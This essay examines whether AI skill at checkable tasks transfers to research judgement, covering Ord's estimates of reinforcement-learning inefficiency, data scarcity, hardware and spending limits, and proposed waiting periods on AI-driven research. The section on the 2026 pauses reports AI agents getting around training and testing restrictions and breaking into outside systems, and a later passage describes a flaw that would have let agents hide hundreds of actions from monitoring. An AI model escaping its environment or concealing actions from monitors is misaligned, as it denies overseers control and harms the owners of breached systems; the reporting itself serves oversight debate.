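Research taste is hard to train partly because nobody can grade it quickly. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score for each, which coding and mathematics provide easily. If 1,000 copies of an agent work continuously on coding tasks that take ten minutes each, they collect about 26 million grades in six months. A team that pursues one research direction for the same six months gets a single result, and its members may still disagree about whether another direction would have worked better.

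Recursive self-improvement requires AI that chooses research directions well, and learning a job requires AI that can improve after a vague complaint or after a client leaves without giving a reason. If skills gained from graded tasks carry over to such work, companies can keep training models on what they can grade. If they don't, models could set records in coding and mathematics for years and still be unable to run a research programme or replace Patel's video editor.

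Most measures of progress can't show whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work, because they use checkable tasks too, as Anthropic's internal index does. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks at work depend on one another and on other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did a task well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its test tasks differ from real ones. The test tasks involve no other agents, and few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

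### How much one grade can teach

In pretraining, a model receives the correct answer after each token it predicts. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that each token provides at most about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

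In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets one grade at the end of the attempt. If its chance of passing is p, the grade carries on average

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail grade provides an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of passing is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 90% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%, because an expected result tells the agent little. An agent with even odds that writes a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, before it is graded learns at most a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining offers about 3 million times as much per token. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, pretraining offers about 30,000 times as much.

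The grade also doesn't show which part of the attempt mattered. If an agent makes 200 decisions while repairing a program and one of them breaks it, a simple training method discourages all 200. The method needs many more attempts to isolate the bad decision.

Ord warns against reading too much into these ratios. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a grader can raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website, whereas reinforcement learning can tell it whether a program works, which users nearly always care about. A single bit is also enough to choose between two methods the model already knows.

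Ord's best guess is that the inefficiency of reinforcement learning leads to a lack of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 a range of abilities that their developers hadn't looked for. Ord expects fewer such surprises as companies rely more on reinforcement learning.

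### Ord's case for a slowdown

In his November 2025 paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tries to measure how much computation reinforcement learning needs to improve a model. He compares two charts that OpenAI published of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, for o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times as much computation to think before answering, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI gave it 100 times as much reinforcement learning, its score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart, which includes o1's successor o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

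From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Earlier research suggests that a model would need to do about 1,000 times as much thinking to get the same improvement as one of these steps. Ord calculates that it would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as thinking does for the same gain.

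Companies made fast progress anyway because they started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining. The table shows how the cost of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes, with the cost of pretraining fixed at 1.

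| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Total cost before | Total cost after | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that each row brings about the same improvement, equivalent to roughly three times as much thinking. He thought the leading companies were probably close to the third row by late 2025. Another millionfold increase from there would use about five years of the world's electricity.

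That leaves longer thinking, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to extra thinking time, and says this led analysts to expect slower progress.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that he expected a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought reinforcement learning still had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases. He expected the contribution of extra computing power to AI progress to fall by about half, though he allowed that a new way to use computation might emerge. He also thought the problem would be worse than benchmarks suggest, because companies train on the abilities they can check and care about.

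### How well the argument holds

The 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts for one company's early models, mostly on one mathematics competition. Ord had no training curves from other developers, but inferred from the similar quality of their models that their curves were no better. Patel cites Ord's estimate but notes that nobody has published a well-fitted trend for this type of training, of the kind researchers published for pretraining.

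The estimate also assumes that the training method stays about as efficient as it was. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mentions a newer method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply with extra training as a common older method's did, though in much smaller experiments. If scores rise twice as steeply, the same gain requires half as many powers of ten of extra training. Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold, and his millionfold increase 1,000-fold, so the estimate is too sensitive to the slope to give a reliable date.

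Epoch AI also doubts that long thinking will stay expensive. It estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one model needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, another needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much. Small models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the price could fall more slowly in practice. Falling prices also help a company that wants the best model today less than they help users who need only last year's abilities.

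Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*. Suppose an agent spends $10 on a task that would cost $100 to have a person do, and a newer agent spends $100 on a task that would cost $1,000. The newer agent uses ten times as much computation, but it is no closer to being too expensive, because both agents cost 10% of what a person would. Ord's worry applies only when that percentage rises. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came without such a rise, but the charts in his essay use invented data.

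METR has since measured something similar, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July 2026. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made it over 20 times faster. Each further 1% improvement takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. The best models were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, and some were never cheaper. This supports Ord's point that spending more on an agent eventually stops being worthwhile, even on a task with a precise score. But the models tested have newer successors, and a program this well optimised is unusually hard to improve.

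### What has happened to the trend

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that the compute used for reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing tenfold every few months. Once it made up a large share of total training compute, perhaps within a year, it could grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, discusses METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. These time horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months, and the essay's best guess was that in 2026 or 2027 growth would slow to its older pace of doubling every seven months. Even then, two years of faster growth would leave horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend. A reader replied that growth in horizons measured at an 80% success rate already seemed to have returned to its earlier pace after o3.

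As of early December 2026, no published measurement shows time horizons returning to doubling every seven months. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, by a METR staff member, reports that forecasts of software ability made in January felt much too conservative within weeks. Scores on Epoch AI's public index kept rising at about 14 points a year until at least September, and Anthropic's progress sped up. Time horizons have become hard to estimate because METR's older tasks are too easy for the best models. Lee notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

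The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to o1 (about 40) was in the easier range, so progress since o1 has been more impressive than the chart makes it look.

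None of this refutes Ord, who expected little slowing before 2027. But it counts against his view that pretraining had largely run its course, if Claude Mythos Preview really was about five times the size of its predecessor. To test his main claim, outsiders would need to know how much the companies now spend on reinforcement learning. If they spend more on it than on pretraining and progress has stayed fast, his estimate of its returns was too low, but if they still spend much less, the expensive increases in reinforcement learning are yet to come.

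### New abilities or old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using the ones it already has. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per try on each of 100 problems, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 90% on 80 of them but reduces it to zero on the other 20.

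| Tries per problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72 |
| 10 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 99 | 80 |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many tries, often 100 or more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made good answers more likely without adding new ways to reason.

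A model can reach the right answer on this test by luck. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept their lead even with many tries.

More training also changed the result in *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problems that the base model never solved, however often it tried. It improved most on tasks where the base model had been weakest.

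Two later experiments help explain the disagreement. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model learned to combine operations in new pairs and then in longer chains, which it didn't learn from training to imitate correct answers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything a small model saw in training. They found that reinforcement learning produced real gains only on problems at the edge of what the model could already do, and only when pretraining had given it some grounding.

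Reinforcement learning can therefore build new skills out of old ones, but it probably can't supply missing parts. Most new proofs and programs combine known steps, so this limit is less severe than it sounds. Epoch AI also credits reinforcement learning with letting models complete many of METR's tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. Even if training only brought out existing abilities, it would still be useful, because the base model's one success in 20 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which try was right.

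### Evidence on transfer

Some of the skill carries over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics gained little elsewhere. But when the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone using two methods, reinforcement learning improved its performance in other areas too, while imitating worked solutions often reduced it. Many of the tests in other areas also had definite answers, so the result is better evidence of transfer between subjects than of transfer to judgement.

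METR tested models' judgement directly in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

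Designing evaluations is part of the work that AI would have to take over to improve itself, so it matters that none of the designs were useful. But a count of useful designs doesn't show how far the designs fell short, so it can stay at zero while they improve.

Records of everyday use also suggest that AI does better on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At Google, by contrast, Naam finds that AI reaches an 80% success rate only on research tasks of about nine minutes. This comparison exaggerates the effect of checkability because the success rates differ. At 90% reliability, Redwood Research expected AI to handle only tasks that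 would take a person hours or days.

Companies' spending is also some evidence of weak transfer. DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that developers now improve models piece by piece. To make a model good at one programming language or one area of finance, for example, they find or generate data for it. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules. Ng still expects piecemeal work to bring rapid progress, since each round generalises a little.

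AI may be able to speed up research even if its skill at checkable tasks carries over poorly to other work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research pace has doubled is for models trained on such tasks, with people still choosing most of the research directions. Poor transfer is a much bigger obstacle to doing research without people.

### Grading by written criteria

Companies can also try to make more work gradable. One way is to write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model check each answer against it. For an email to a client about a late invoice, the rubric might give three points for stating the right amount, two for explaining the delay and one for a polite tone. An email that gets the amount and tone right but omits the explanation scores four out of six. The model can learn more from several separate marks than from a single pass or fail.

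In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a model to grade the answers against rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models whose grader gave only an overall rating. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model as the grader, so the result shows that models can learn to satisfy written criteria, not that doctors or patients would notice an equal improvement.

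A rubric is only as good as its writer's understanding of the task. A model might learn to mention every point in the rubric and still send an email that annoys the client. The grading model also has weaknesses that training can exploit, and it may mix real faults with trivial ones, as the AI reviewer did in the NeurIPS experiment.

People could do the grading, but slowly. If a METR employee needed an hour to judge each proposed evaluation, grading 10,000 of them would take that person about five working years. Companies may get further by having people grade a few hundred answers, then checking how well a model's grades match theirs on new answers. Training on such grades would still teach a model only what the graders can recognise, and experts often disagree about which research ideas are good until somebody has tried them.

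### Whether the text will run out

Models got their breadth from pretraining, so the supply of text for pretraining matters for transfer. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and projected that developers would run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A 2022 version of the paper had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, so these dates could change.

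Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text. If the amount of training data triples every year, quadrupling the supply this way makes it last only about 15 months longer. Ng writes that the leading companies have already used nearly all the open information on the web.

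AI developers could generate more training text with their own models, but training on it can make later models much worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text from the previous one. Given a passage about old church architecture, the ninth version continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

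Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 100 mentions an unusual type of invoice, and each version of a model learns from 100 documents that the previous version wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions it, in which case the next version never learns that such invoices exist and can't write about them.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that no sensible developer would throw away the original text. They compared training in which each round's new data replaces the old data with training in which the new data is added to the old. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Experiments with language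 models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

This reply answers the worry that collapse is inevitable, but a model can keep its errors small without learning anything new. In current practice, the new information usually comes from outside the model. Developers paraphrase real documents, use a stronger model to teach a weaker one, or keep only the generated answers that pass a check. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia trained one of its reasoning models partly on output from DeepSeek-R1, and that Microsoft trained one on output from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models did well on benchmarks.

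A company with the best model can't train it on the output of a stronger one, so it depends more on checking its own model's output. It can generate a million proofs and keep the correct ones, but it can't filter a million business plans in the same way. A shortage of human text would therefore probably widen the gap between models' skill at checkable work and their skill at other work.

### Limits that models have passed

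People have been wrong before about what language models can't do. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, has long argued that they can't plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), which he wrote with two colleagues, used block-stacking puzzles in which misleading words replaced the usual ones. ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles François Chollet began in 2019, tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level math problems. In 2024 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said he expected AI to be unable to solve FrontierMath's hardest questions for at least several years.

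| Test | Earlier best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised block puzzles | Under 5%, before September 2024 | 53%, o1-preview, September 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% for GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% at launch, March 2025 | 77%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

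The FrontierMath figures come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, which the Chinese outlet QbitAI published in September. They aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but that explains at most a small part of the rise. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose similarly within six months.

Some sceptics have also underestimated AI's originality. In late 2025, they were still arguing that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Within a year, AI had helped to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

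This record is a strong reason to doubt claims that a current model's failure on a checkable test reveals a permanent limit. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because a program can grade every test in the table. Once researchers turn a supposed limit into a test with definite answers, they also give companies something to train on. Marcus made a related point about METR's chart in *The latest AI scaling graph*, arguing that gains in software may not extend to fields where developers can't easily produce checked examples.

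The list also leaves out the claims that have held up so far. Models still don't keep what they learn from one job to the next, and they still make too many mistakes on short tasks to work for long without supervision. People may remember the failed predictions better because record scores get more news coverage than continuing weaknesses.

METR's evaluation-design task could show whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. Companies can't easily train models on it, because METR's staff have to score each design. If the next few models start producing useful evaluations without special training for the task, skills from coding and mathematics will have carried over to a part of research that no program can grade.

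## How hardware, money and deliberate pauses limit the pace

An AI that could run its own research would still need chips for its experiments, money to pay for them and a company willing to let it continue. A company can stop a training run in a day, and nervous investors can make it cut its hardware orders within a few quarters. Expanding the hardware supply takes years, because suppliers have already sold much of what they will make in 2027 and some new factories won't open until the end of the decade.

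### From capital to working chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft build much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

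More money doesn't buy more computation straight away. In October, Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeds supply.

AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data quickly. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* describes the shortage of processors as mainly a shortage of memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM. According to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4, a new generation of HBM, that it will make in 2027, and it expects the shortage to get worse that year and last into 2028.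 TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* reports that SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, and that one of the company's new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't open until that year.

Memory makers profit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts may be too gloomy, and their contracts are better evidence of a shortage. Samsung has long-term agreements for 60–70% of its production capacity, and Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix has them for over half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. HBM output could still grow during a shortage. A Samsung executive said HBM could rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, which would increase HBM output by almost half even if total DRAM production didn't grow.

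The chips then need a building with enough power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, can supply 1,246 megawatts to its computing hardware. It has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

That pace will be hard to keep up. The largest site still under construction in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts by mid-2028. To stay on trend, the largest site would by then need about six times as much computing capacity as today's largest. Fairwater will have only 1.8 times the electrical power of Colossus 2, so its chips would need to do more than three times as much computation per watt. But companies can spread their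 work over several sites, so slower growth at the largest one wouldn't necessarily slow AI progress.

### Grid connections and the Texas pause

Texas has 15 of the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to join the grid. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) describes the resulting delay to the grid operator's plans.

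The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that on that day the operator, ERCOT, stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, which can leave a finished building idle within months. ERCOT also suspended its first joint study of large power users, which mostly affects sites that would open later. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the approvals or the study had resumed.

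Texas resumed issuing environmental permits on 16 November, after a separate pause that began in September, but sites with permits still need a grid connection. ERCOT must report by 10 December, and regulators will discuss its findings a week later. The pause could last well into 2027. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised during her campaign to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws.

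Companies will build less than the 474 gigawatts in the queue, which is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totaling 302 gigawatts, from its first study and conditionally placed 204 projects, totaling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. Even those 66 gigawatts are over three times the total power capacity of Epoch AI's 99 sites, so a long pause in Texas would matter, although companies could move some projects to other states.

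### What happens if hardware or spending stalls

Progress would continue for a while even if companies stopped adding chips. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, and better software would get more out of them. Suppose a company's stock of chips and the efficiency of its software each triple every year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. If the stock of chips stops growing, effective compute still triples over the next year, which is half as many doublings as before. Later gains would probably be smaller, because researchers would be testing harder ideas with the same chips.

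More efficient software can also free chips for research. Fitzgerald quotes Meta's forecast that its Muse model will become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve users and half for research. If serving users took a tenth as many chips, the company would free 45% of all its chips and nearly double the number available for research, unless lower costs led people to use the model more.

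The growth of computing power can slow even if spending doesn't fall. If a company owns 100,000 chips and buys another 100,000 every year, its stock grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. Rising prices also slow growth. JP Morgan expects DRAM prices to reach five times their 2024 level by the end of 2026, so part of the extra spending will cover higher prices instead of more hardware.

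The companies increasingly need outside money to keep increasing their spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the past year, 70% less than the year before. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined shortfall of $45 billion in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies a further shortfall of about $163 billion.

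Investors have begun to react. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value the day after its results, though slow growth in its search business also contributed. But customers are still buying. Third-quarter revenue grew 39% to $46 billion at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud.

A loss of confidence would probably affect orders for later years first, because companies have already committed to so many purchases. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Such commitments would keep new chips arriving for some time, but they would also make a fall in revenue much harder to withstand.

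### The pauses of 2026

Developers also slowed down deliberately in 2026. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got around restrictions on their training or testing and, in some cases, broke into outside systems.

In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In September it paused training again, on its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI also shelved a planned release during the year, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments.

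These episodes are good evidence that a developer will stop briefly when its own systems misbehave, but weaker evidence about whether it would give up a lead. OpenAI says the September pause hurt it competitively, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after training resumed.

Anthropic's latest delay is more informative because no incident forced it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, more than 100 other employees are following, and Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with security by January.

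Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, so if all its progress stopped for six weeks, it would lose about 12 weeks of progress at the old pace. The real loss will be less because the company's smaller-scale research continues. In early December, OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, while Anthropic was still holding back its next pretraining run.

### Pressure to keep going

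Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. Their endorsements, like the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, are evidence of what people in the industry want, but not of what their companies will do if a rival keeps going. KSL points out that Amodei made his appeal while METR was finding that his company had doubled its pace. The speed-up began long before the appeal, so it isn't evidence of bad faith, but the appeal had not yet produced a slowdown.

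A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, but agreeing with them to slow down together could break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A law would solve this problem, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's opposition among the main obstacles. His administration doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China.

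The American lead in hardware is large by one measure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is roughly the capacity the largest American sites had in the second half of 2024. Six weeks is short compared with a gap of about two years. But one site doesn't show China's total capacity, and American export rules don't stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. The two governments' talks on AI could make a slowdown easier to accept if they led to limits that each side could check.

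Financial incentives don't always favour faster development. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and the shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would help AI companies financially because each new model costs more than the last. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down.

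David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning a leading company is shaping rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in the open. The proposal is too vague to settle the point, because Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier but gives no threshold.

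### How to limit automated AI research

One way to slow AI-driven research specifically is to delay when a new model starts helping to build the next one. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving capabilities. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Regulators could extend the wait, and safety work would get limited exceptions.

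Burtsev's model of the feedback loop gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose each research cycle takes three months before any wait and turns a gain of 1 into a gain of 1.5, and the full wait is then added to every cycle.

| Wait after each new model | Most that a gain can grow in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 times |
| 14 days | 4.1 times |
| 60 days | 2.7 times |
| 90 days | 2.3 times |

Even the longest wait slows the loop without stopping it. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

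Amodei also wants the law to restrict full recursive self-improvement. To slow frontier development more generally, he suggests either capping the computation that companies may use for improving capabilities or forbidding them to train and deploy models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose something similar, with a series of capability levels that a company could enter only after proving its safeguards. They would measure the levels partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and at 50% its perplexity would be 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. A new harness could also make a model much better at research without changing its perplexity.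 Altman and Brockman don't say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Any such rule must define capability research, which is hard. Suppose an agent studies why models forget old lessons when they learn new ones. Its findings could help a model keep refusing dangerous requests, which is safety work, or learn a job, which is a new capability. A company could describe the research as whichever kind the rule allowed.

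Inspectors would also need reliable records of what the agents did. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

Dean Ball worries that fear of runaway AI will lead to rules against ordinary uses of AI in research. In Hyperdimensional, before the November proposals, he supported laws that keep people in control, regular audits, and outside evaluators working within the companies. But he warned that a ban on using AI to improve AI would also hamper safety work, because every leading company relies on AI for tasks such as monitoring other agents and finding security flaws.

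This is a strong objection to a general ban. It is weaker against a waiting period, because researchers could keep using every earlier model. But an exception for safety research raises the problem of definition again, since Ball himself notes that work on alignment can also improve capabilities. A rule that people must approve every major training run would be easier to define and closer to his main concern. But it would do little to slow a company whose managers approved the AI's plans within an hour.
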